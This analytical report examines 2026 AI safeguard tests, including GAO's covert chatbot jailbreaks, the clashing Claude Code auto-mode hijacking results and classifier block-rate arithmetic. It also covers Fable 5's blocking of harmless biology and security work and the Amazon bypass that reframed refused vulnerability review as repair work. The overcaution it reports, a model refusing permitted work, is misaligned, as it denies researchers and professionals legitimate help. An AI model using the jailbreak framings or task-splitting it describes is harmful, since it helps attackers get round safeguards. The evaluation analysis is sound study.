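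GAO chose two scenarios after talking to experts, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). One was a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and the other an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. GAO randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario and called them Platforms A to D, without revealing which chatbot each label referred to.

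*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the procedure in more detail. The investigators used individual accounts and posed as ordinary people with little knowledge of AI. They began with prewritten prompts from government, non-profit and academic sources, which all four chatbots refused. They then improvised, using common jailbreak techniques and writing each new message in response to the last answer. This worked on all four chatbots, in less than 12 hours each. Every chatbot would have received a perfect score on a benchmark made only of the prewritten prompts.

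GAO reports that its prompts triggered responses including refusals, deleted content and suspended accounts. Some came too late to stop the testing. Brinsa reports that one company suspended the investigators' account only after testing had ended, and that two others deleted parts of the chat history the day after. GAO couldn't tell whether those deletions were safeguards or errors.

OpenAI counted individual responses, while GAO looked at whether the investigators ended up with a usable plan, which they did. In a letter to GAO, OpenAI wrote that it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found three that fell short of its current policy, so about 99.1% were acceptable by that measure.

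Both counts could be accurate. Someone can assemble a plan from a few bad answers among hundreds, or even from answers that are each acceptable alone. OpenAI was also grading its own product against its own policy, while GAO used a different criterion. GAO's count is more relevant to the risk of an attack, because an attacker keeps the whole conversation. OpenAI's count is more useful for finding which answers to fix.

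GAO's grading was unusually thorough. Its investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies. They visited the suggested locations, photographed suggested materials in shops and checked whether buying them would have to be reported. They didn't build or attack anything, and they couldn't check every step because of safety and time limits. The automated grader that FAR.AI used for its leaderboard scored answers for detail and relevance, but not correctness. Checks like GAO's would be impossible for thousands of answers, so testers who want to grade that many have to check each one less thoroughly.

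One success per chatbot is enough to show that people with ordinary accounts and common techniques could get this kind of help from each of these chatbots in spring 2026, but four tests can't show how often such attempts would succeed. If we treat the four tests, all successful, as a random sample of similar attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 40% to 100%. For any one chatbot, with one success in one test, it is 2.5% to 100%.

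The tests also couldn't be used to rank the chatbots even if GAO had named them, because GAO tested two on one scenario and two on the other, and it notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. GAO's times of under 12 hours can't be compared with the six hours UK AISI took to break GPT-5.5's safeguards either, because UK AISI was looking for a universal jailbreak, whereas GAO stopped as soon as a chatbot had produced one potentially feasible plan.

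The result may not fully apply to the companies' current products, which have changed since the spring. It is also limited because, as GAO acknowledges, the information wasn't new. The chatbots put it together in hours instead of weeks or months. That could still help an attacker a lot, but measuring how much would require giving the same task to people without a chatbot.

### The average attack and the best attack

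The widest disagreement of 2026 is over Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. Two careful tests produced opposite results on hijacking through material the agent reads, which is a different problem from misuse by the user.

Claude Code originally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users approved 93% of these requests and gradually stopped paying attention to them. In auto mode, classifiers make the decision instead. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026, arguing in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that it would catch more of the dangerous commands.

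Anthropic had also commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, an outside tester that worked on Fable 5's safeguards too. Trajectory Labs ran 72 hijacking scenarios ten times each against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. Anthropic's Boris Cherny shared a chart showing an attack success rate of 0.00% and wrote that layers of defences could bring the success rate of unseen attacks down to approximately zero.

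Less than two weeks after auto mode became the default, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) described an attack on the same model in the same mode that succeeded in 60% to 80% of runs. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who specialises in AI agents and writes as wunderwuzzi, got Claude Code to run an attacker's code on the user's computer. Rehberger says the sample was small.

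Chance can't explain a gap this large. By the rule of three, 720 independent failures would mean a true success rate of at most about 0.4% for scenarios like those in the test. The runs weren't fully independent, since each scenario ran ten times. If the ten runs of a scenario always succeeded or failed together, the limit would be about 4%. With either limit, the two decimal places in "0.00%" overstate the test's precision. If Rehberger's 80% meant eight successes in ten runs, the 95% confidence interval would go from about 44% to 97%, far above both limits.

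Cornelißen (2026) concludes in *0,00 Prozent im Test, 80 Prozent im Angriff* that both figures are correct. Trajectory Labs measured the average success rate of attacks across a set of scenarios, while Rehberger developed one attack specifically to beat this target and measured how reliably it worked.

Adding Rehberger's attack to the commissioned test would hardly have changed the average. If this 73rd scenario succeeded in eight of ten runs, the total would be eight successes in 730 runs, or 1.1%, which most readers would still consider a very good result. But a real attacker who knew about that attack would have no reason to use the other 72 scenarios, and would succeed most of the time.

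The 0.00% is therefore good evidence that auto mode stops many kinds of hijacking. But Rehberger's result contradicts the broader claim that unseen attacks would almost never succeed. A test of 72 scenarios couldn't have established that claim, because nobody can sample from attacks that don't exist yet. Cornelißen also covers a second researcher who got past auto mode in a completely different way, which is some evidence that the weakness wasn't a one-off.

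*Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told Rehberger the behaviour was working as designed. This suggests that the company and the researcher disagree about what auto mode is supposed to prevent. If a developer doesn't consider something a failure, its own tests won't count it as one, however often it happens. Rehberger concludes that auto mode can't replace running the agent in an isolated environment and monitoring what it does. That advice holds even if the true success rate of most attacks is close to zero, because isolation limits the damage from any attack that works.

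### Which results can be compared?

The table sets out the main differences between these tests.

| Test | Goals | Attacker | Tries | How the tester judged success | Configuration | Number reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's weapons benchmarks | Private requests about chemical and biological weapons | Prepared attacks, some over several turns | Rate for one attempt | Gray Swan's criterion for a "break" | Safeguards not given with the headline rates | 1.4% to 6.2% for three new models |
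| Gray Swan's November competition | Set by the organiser | 4,508 people, adaptive | 5.7 million messages | Gray Swan's criterion for a "break" | Anonymous models | 2.8% of messages |
| Artificial Analysis' index | Clearly harmful requests and harmless counterparts | Includes common adversarial techniques | Fixed sets of requests | Whether the model refused or answered | Closed models through the developer's API, open ones without classifiers | A weighted score |
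| GAO's covert tests | Two attack scenarios | Investigators posing as ordinary users, adaptive | Up to 24 working hours per chatbot | Investigators and outside experts checked the plans | Public chatbots in spring 2026 | Four of four |
| Trajectory Labs' test | 72 hijacking scenarios | Firm hired by the developer | Ten per scenario | Whether the hijacking succeeded | Opus 5 in auto mode | 0.00% of runs |
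| wunderwuzzi's test | Running an attacker's code | One expert, attack aimed at this target | Small sample | Whether the code ran | Opus 5 in auto mode | 60% to 80% of runs |

No two rows meet the conditions that Chouldechova and colleagues set for comparing attack success rates, so subtracting or averaging the rows' numbers makes no sense. The last two rows come closest because they cover the same product, model and type of attack. The goals and attackers still differ, but the comparison is useful because the second result shows a gap in the first.

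Comparing models within one row is safer. Gray Swan's benchmark rates can rank models in the same domain if the differences are large enough. Scores on the Artificial Analysis index can rank closed models by the overall balance it measures, but a comparison between a closed and an open model also reflects the open model's lack of classifiers. FAR.AI's leaderboard can also rank models, since FAR.AI tested four under identical conditions and estimated the cost of a reliable jailbreak. GAO's results can't be used to rank models.

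This is already an improvement on two years earlier. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) complained that developers mostly reported results on benchmarks they chose themselves, and that nothing ensured that major models were tested on the same benchmarks. They cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. In response, they ran 24 models through the same five benchmarks. Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis now each cover more than 50 models, so a reader can at least compare many models on one test.

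Rankings from different tests can also support each other even when the numbers aren't comparable. In July 2026, FAR.AI searched for universal jailbreaks and found none on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and hundreds on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In November, Gray Swan found lower success rates for OpenAI's two new models than for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The models, attacks and measures were different, but OpenAI's models did better both times. This makes it more likely that the difference reflects the two companies' safeguards rather than one tester's choice of questions.

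## What does a high block rate cost legitimate users?

A safeguard can reach a 100% block rate by blocking everything, so a block rate means little without the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the safeguard also blocks. SecureBio measured both rates for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic reported a block rate of "over 99%" for Fable 5 without a false positive rate, warning only that the new classifier would flag more harmless coding requests.

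### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 1% of the rest. It would block 99 harmful requests and 9,999 legitimate ones, so only about 1% of its blocks would be correct.

This happens because harmful requests are so rare. If h is the share of requests that are harmful, r the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the false positive rate, then

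share of blocks that are right = r × h / (r × h + f × (1 − h))

Catching all 100 harmful requests instead of 99 would hardly change the share of blocks that are correct. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise that share to 9%, and raising it to half would require a rate of about 0.01%, or one harmless request in 10,000. Cunningham and colleagues' final system refused 0.05% of production traffic, which would be 500 blocks in a million requests. If 99 of those were correct, four in five blocks would still be mistakes.

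The classifier in the example interrupts about 101 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. That seems justified if it prevents help with a biological weapon, especially if a slightly weaker model answers the harmless requests instead. It is too much disruption to stop a crude phishing email. A single block is also poor evidence against a user, so a developer that banned people after one block would mostly ban innocent people.

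An average false positive rate doesn't show which users are wrongly blocked. A rate of 1% could mean that every user has one legitimate request in a hundred blocked, or that one user in a hundred, perhaps a virologist, has every legitimate request blocked.

### The safety margin

Anthropic designed Fable 5's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, which it made much wider than for any earlier model. In cybersecurity, the classifiers were meant to stop clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as looking for vulnerabilities. The margin covered additional requests that were less likely to be harmful than either kind.

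A wide margin helps against minor jailbreaks. Suppose dangerous requests score at least 0.7, and an attacker's disguise lowers any request's score by 0.2. If the threshold is just below 0.7, dangerous requests that would normally score less than about 0.9 get through. If the threshold is 0.4, the disguise helps only requests that would normally score between 0.4 and 0.6, none of which are dangerous. A disguise that lowered scores by 0.5 would get dangerous requests past either threshold, so a wide margin helps much less against a strong universal jailbreak.

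At the end of June 2026, Anthropic judged that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then was minor. That may well be right, but Anthropic decides where the margin ends, and therefore which jailbreaks count as minor.

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Harmless and dangerous biology are hard to separate. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom.

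### "Less than 5% of sessions"

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic said its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure counts correct blocks as well as mistakes, and its denominator is all sessions, including those of people who never ask about biology or security. It is therefore not a false positive rate, although Varin Khera, co-founder of the security company SECStrike.ai, described it to SecurityWeek as a false positive rate of roughly 5%. If 3% of sessions were about biology and every one of them fell back to the weaker model, the overall figure could still be under 5%.

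The 5% figure also counts sessions instead of requests. If a session has 20 requests and each has the same independent chance of being blocked, blocks in 5% of sessions correspond to blocks on about 0.26% of requests. An agent that takes hundreds of steps on one task has many more chances to trigger a classifier.

Security staff triggered the classifiers far more often than average. Khera's team found that ordinary defensive terms often set off the fallback, including "CVE", the label for entries in the public catalogue of known software flaws. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics.

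Biologists had similar trouble. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reports a complaint from the immunologist Derya Unutmaz that the model flagged the word "cancer". The article also lists users' bug reports, including one from someone who only wanted help editing a CV for an application security job. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that some sessions stopped mid-task. In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, Cremieux argued that if every new model had these safeguards, people couldn't ask about their own health or get help with undergraduate coursework, and research into new treatments would suffer.

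Complaints like these show what kinds of mistakes the classifiers made, but not how often they made them, since people rarely post about requests that work. The complaints about biology, though, fit Anthropic's own account that the classifiers blocked almost everything in that field at launch.

The complaints also leave out safeguards that users couldn't see. At launch, Fable 5 had hidden limits on requests about developing advanced AI models. Anthropic later made these limits visible, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". Hidden safeguards are harder to correct because users can't report a false positive if they don't know a safeguard has intervened.

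The blocks had a commercial cost too. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

### How Anthropic loosened the safeguards

Anthropic updated the biology classifier on 7 August 2026. It rewrote the rules that the classifier learns from, describing harmless uses in much more detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

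The change mainly helps doctors with clinical questions and people who want to interpret lab results, understand symptoms or learn biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Claude Opus 5, so Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic doubles a science benchmark score with Fable 5.1*, points out that the 85% reduction is relative, and that Anthropic published neither an absolute false positive rate nor the make-up of its test set. If the old classifier blocked 90% of ordinary health questions, an 85% cut would leave 13.5% blocked, compared with 1.5% if it had blocked 10%.

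Anthropic has also described the figure in two ways. In August, it called the figure a fall in all biology-related fallbacks, which could include some correct blocks. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes it as a fall in how often the safeguards fire on benign elementary biology and medical requests. The two descriptions would match only if nearly all of the fallbacks had been for such requests.

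Anthropic changed its cybersecurity safeguards when it launched Fable 5.1 on 1 September. It reported 60% fewer false positives, which it also described as around 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code. Part of the drop comes from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. For example, if interventions fell from 100 to 40, and 25 of the 60 removed had been correct under the old rules, the classifier would be making only 35 fewer mistakes. Anthropic doesn't give the actual split.

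Fable 5.1 still blocks requests to find vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which attackers often have to work from because they lack the source code. Requests for penetration testing and exploit writing also still go to an Opus model.

The number of false positives depends partly on what the developer intends to block. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier isn't meant to block. Anthropic means to block professional virology, so sending a virologist's harmless question to a weaker model doesn't count as a false positive, even though the virologist gets a worse answer.

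LatchBio, which makes biology benchmarks, did 10,552 runs of Fable 5.1 on launch day to measure how much professional work was still blocked. The model refused every long task and nearly all biosecurity and therapeutics tasks, and on one benchmark it answered only 7 of 100. It was more helpful with writing analysis code, and it never refused tasks about model organisms such as zebrafish and mice. But it refused some lower-risk work, such as assessing how a person's genetic variants affect their response to a drug.

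These results are compatible with the 85% because the August update was mostly for health and education questions, while LatchBio tested research tasks. The refusal rate also varied with the software around the model. On one benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in an agent program called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code. Outside biosecurity, most refusals came after the model had started work, typically after it had run four commands. A user without fallback could therefore lose a partly finished analysis.

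The system card also lists a 0% refusal rate for Fable 5.1 on harmless requests through the API. Anthropic measured this rate without the classifiers that run in the product, so it shows only that the model itself rarely refuses harmless requests.

Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same underlying model. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, while Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its production safeguards on. The safeguards probably explain much of the gap, though some of it could be chance.

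### Did the looser safeguards miss more harmful requests?

Anthropic published no miss rate or outside retest for biology with the August update. It said only that it had verified the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research, which could mean 90% of the time or 99.9%.

The missing figure matters because the 85% drop in fallbacks could come from a better classifier or from a higher threshold, and only the higher threshold would reduce safety. Anthropic describes a better classifier, but its diagram of the update also shows a narrower safety margin, so a minor jailbreak might now give an attacker something more useful. LatchBio's results are somewhat reassuring because the model almost always refused work on dangerous pathogens, but LatchBio wasn't trying to get round the safeguards.

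Anthropic published much more about cybersecurity. The system card reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" a test of what share of harmful examples they flag, meaning that they reached the top of the scale. The test measures how often the classifiers miss harmful requests, but only on Anthropic's own examples, and a top score can't show how they would do on harder ones. Against Anthropic's automated attacker, Fable 5.1 did about as well as Fable 5.

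Outside firms also tested the new cyber safeguards before launch:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak, and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.
- 10a Labs tried over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon.
- Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones. It got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

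By the rule of three, Gray Swan's result for the harmful questions is compatible with a success rate of up to about 3% for similar questions and attacks. Although Anthropic had contracted Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs, the three results together are decent evidence that the looser cyber safeguards didn't become easy to break. There is no comparable evidence for the biology update.

Trajectory Labs' partial successes also show how blocking more would affect legitimate users. In ten sessions, its testers split an attack into requests that were each defensive or educational and allowed by Anthropic's policy, such as fixing a bug or explaining a type of vulnerability. In four of those sessions, the testers got a working exploit, but only because a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. To stop this by judging each request separately, Anthropic would have to block bug fixes and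 explanations that programmers ask for all the time.

### Different thresholds for vetted users

A developer can check who some of its users are and block fewer of their requests, instead of looking for one threshold that suits everyone. Anthropic says that in 2025 it let some users have models without the usual classifier restrictions, after staff had examined whether their organisation was legitimate, whether it followed Anthropic's policies and how well it protected its information.

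There are now two main programmes. Security teams can apply for one of three levels of access, all of which include Anthropic's most capable models with fewer blocks, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The generally available models still block most cyber work. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives biologists safeguards meant for professional research and leaves the other safeguards on. When Fable 5.1 launched, the biology programme invited only selected US organisations, and Buntz found no published admission criteria. Life scientists can now apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

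The base-rate formula shows why looser blocking makes sense for vetted users. Suppose vetting produces a group in which one request in 100,000 is harmful, instead of one in 10,000. The classifier from the invented example would then block about 1,000 harmless requests for each harmful one. Strict blocking prevents less harm in such a group, and it does more damage to users whose work is mostly about the blocked subjects.

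But vetting can fail, because a credential shows that someone is a scientist but not what they intend to do. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous work look like ordinary research. A state weapons programme could presumably set up a laboratory with convincing paperwork or steal a real laboratory's account. Each such failure is more serious than a jailbreak that gets one or two answers from the public model, because the attacker gets a more capable model with fewer safeguards.

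Vetting can be combined with other safeguards. Safeguards unrelated to their work still apply to members of the biology programme, and security teams request only the level of access they need. The developer also knows who its vetted users are, so it can investigate suspicious work and withdraw access. Anthropic noticed and blocked the five cases that Gounder discusses, although nobody can tell how many it missed. Gounder is concerned that no law required Anthropic to block them.

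For advanced biology, vetting users looks better than setting a single threshold for everyone. A threshold loose enough for virologists would give the same help to attackers who would fail a basic check. Vetting also suits the field because most professional biologists work for institutions that a developer can investigate. It does less for students and independent security researchers, who may have no organisation to vouch for them and would then have to use the public model, however many harmless requests it blocks.

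## What part did testing play in the return of Claude Fable 5?

In June 2026, the US government forced Claude Fable 5 offline over a jailbreak, three days after its public release. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier, which Anthropic said blocked the jailbreak in "over 99% of cases". The government gave reasons other than this test result for letting the model return.

### Release and suspension

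Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. That day it also gave a small group of partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said the government had known the release date and hadn't objected. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours red-teaming the safeguards before launch.

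Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and security officials were unhappy about how many organisations Anthropic had allowed to use an earlier version of Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

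That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, got Fable 5 to do security work that its safeguards should have blocked. Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy also stressed that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading model, including other companies' models. Axios reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning. Fortune (2026) reports that it was unclear whether Amazon had run its tests at the White House's request.

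Accounts of the Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The models stayed up, and at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

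Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story based on a copy of the letter (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality and switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m. CNAS notes that nobody had used these powers to restrict an AI model before.

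### What the bypass showed

Amazon's report isn't public. The only outside expert known to have read it is Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic sent it to her for an opinion. She said Anthropic wasn't paying her, according to an article in The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026).

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it cooperated when they presented the task as ordinary repair work. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

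Moussouris considers all of this normal defensive work, because programmers need a model that can fix a flaw, explain why the fix matters and check that it works. She argued that Anthropic couldn't meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying to would make the model worse at defence. But Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses.

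Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. On 12 June, it said that the technique had found a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. In Anthropic's later tests, many weaker models did find the same flaws. All eight that it asked to produce the exploit demonstration could do so, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, and Anthropic's own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

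David Sacks, an adviser to the president, gave the administration's side on X on 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the safeguards that separate Fable from the full cyber abilities of Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the controls after Amodei refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem.

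Anthropic looked at what the technique had produced, which weaker models could also produce, while officials were more worried about what it might produce next. One official told Axios that other companies' models weren't a national-security threat because they didn't exceed the bar that Mythos had set. According to CyberScoop, the administration also concluded that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable 5, foreign adversaries could too.

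Using the same technique on code with flaws that only Mythos can find could have helped settle this. Researchers like known and planted flaws because they can check the model's answers against them, but such flaws don't show how far a technique can go. If Fable 5 found the harder flaws, the government's concern would be justified. If the classifiers stopped it, or the technique failed on the harder code, Anthropic's view would look much better. Neither side has published such a test.

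Anthropic's comparison with other models also has limits. The models' training data may have included descriptions of publicly known flaws, which would make those flaws easier for all of them, and Anthropic hasn't said whether the exploit demonstration used a publicly known flaw. Nor has it published how it prompted the other models or how many tries it gave them.

Calling the whole finding routine also conflicts with a list Anthropic published after Fable 5's return, which sets out what its cyber classifiers should and shouldn't block. Fixing simple or already identified flaws is listed as a benign use, which supports Anthropic's account of most of what Amazon did. But exploit development is listed as a high-risk activity that the classifiers should block. By that standard, the one exploit demonstration was a real failure of the safeguards, and it was minor only because weaker models could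 do the same.

Most of the security researchers who spoke publicly sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories argued that models of this class are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that professionals already used other models for the same work.

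The signatories are well placed to know what their profession does with AI. But Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read the Amazon report when they signed. Their argument is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws more effectively than any other model. If that is true, it matters a great deal whether a jailbreak of Fable 5 can give someone access to those abilities.

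### From suspension to return

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington for talks by Sunday 14 June, but the talks ended without agreement two days later. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer can currently provide. By 18 June, the two sides were reportedly working on a deal that included a shared method for judging how dangerous a jailbreak is.

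On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a selected set of US organisations. In his letter, quoted in *Fable's Return and Fallout*, he cited "significant progress" in the talks. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had determined that "appropriate safeguards" were in place.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The main technical change was the new classifier, which Anthropic had trained while working closely with the government.

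### "Over 99% of cases"

Anthropic announced the classifier's result in one sentence, writing that the specific technique in the Amazon report "is blocked in over 99% of cases". It didn't credit any outside tester, so it presumably made the measurement itself.

The figure covers one technique, and Anthropic had a written description of that technique before training the classifier to stop it. We should expect a high block rate on such a test if the training worked at all. The figure isn't an estimate of how often Fable 5's safeguards stop jailbreaks in general, or even jailbreaks for finding software flaws.

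When the new classifier blocks a request, the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic lists Opus 4.8 among the models that can find the same flaws and produce the same exploit demonstration, so someone who repeats Amazon's experiment might be blocked and still get a similar result from the weaker model. The classifier improves security only if the technique could have extracted something from Fable 5 that Opus 4.8 can't provide, and Anthropic says the report didn't show that it could.

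The number of cases isn't public. Anthropic adds that in "a very small fraction of cases" the model may still provide some information. If its testers saw at least one such case, they must have tried more than 100, since one miss in 100 would be a block rate of exactly 99%. One miss in just over 100 cases would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 5%.

We also don't know how much the cases varied. If they were near-duplicates, such as many runs on the few programs in Amazon's report, the classifier could be detecting features of that code.

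Anthropic also doesn't say whether a person or a model graded the answers that weren't blocked, or by what standard. The system records blocks, but deciding that an answer isn't "detailed enough to help a cyberattacker" takes judgement. Since the company already considered the original answers routine defensive work, it could have reported almost no dangerous help even before it added the new classifier.

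The most important missing information is whether anyone tried to adapt the technique to the new classifier. Amazon's researchers had succeeded by changing how they presented a task that Fable 5 had refused, so an attacker would probably change the presentation again. Anthropic says the classifier targets the behaviour in the report. It should be hard to get round if it detects that behaviour however someone asks for it, but a small change might be enough if it mainly detects the requests in the report. Either kind of classifier could block over 99% of attempts with the original technique.

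News coverage dropped some of these details. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gave the block rate as "99.9%" and referred to "techniques" in the plural. A block rate of 99.9% would mean one miss in 1,000 attempts, while "over 99%" could mean almost ten.

### CAISI's judgement

In the same passage, Anthropic writes that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". This is an overall opinion of the safeguards and doesn't confirm the 99% figure. It includes no block rate, and Anthropic doesn't say that CAISI checked its measurement.

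The opinion is also known only through Anthropic. Neither CAISI nor the Commerce Department appears to have published a statement about how strong the safeguards are. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, which suggests some testing took place, but he gave no findings. It isn't public how long CAISI tested, how many attacks it tried, what access it had or whether it found any jailbreaks.

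News reports sometimes made the endorsement sound more direct than it was. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, correctly credits the 99% figure to Anthropic. But he writes that, according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers "described" the new safeguards as extraordinarily strong. Anthropic wrote only that the researchers "agree", so the wording may be Anthropic's. Poireault also leaves out that the judgement covered the old safeguards.

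Amazon's researchers had got past the old safeguards, which were in force when CAISI's own department issued the order. CAISI's judgement can still be right, because strong safeguards can have narrow jailbreaks. But if CAISI thought the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, its opinion does little to support the idea that the government waited for weak safeguards to become strong.

At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said the original order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member of Congress asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this work belonged elsewhere in the department and named CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026).

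Kessler's answer doesn't establish that CAISI assessed the Amazon report before the order, and only about a day passed between Jassy's call and the letter. CAISI may have assessed what the underlying model could do rather than how well the safeguards held. It may have examined the safeguards only after the order, or had reservations that Anthropic's summary leaves out. A published assessment would show which of these is right.

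### Why did the government lift the controls?

Lutnick explained the decision only briefly, announcing that BIS had evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models and was withdrawing the controls. In export law, diversion means a product reaches people who aren't supposed to have it. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it wasn't immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

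*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the commitments mentioned in Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, which Reuters saw. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Cybersecurity News also describes the commitments as the letter's basis for lifting the controls.

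Anthropic described its side of the arrangement in more concrete terms. It promised to:

- give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help the testers
- report significant jailbreaks quickly and share the new safeguards for independent testing
- provide staff and computing power for joint research
- help develop a voluntary standard for the whole industry

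Anthropic was already doing some of this work with the government. But the commitments are the only reason that the reported letter directly supports. They also apply to both models, which matters because the order did too.

The new classifier can explain at most the half of the government's decision that concerned Fable 5, because a classifier on Fable 5 doesn't make Mythos 5 less capable or change who can use it. Yet the government let some organisations use Mythos 5 again four days before Fable 5's controls ended, and then lifted the controls on both models together.

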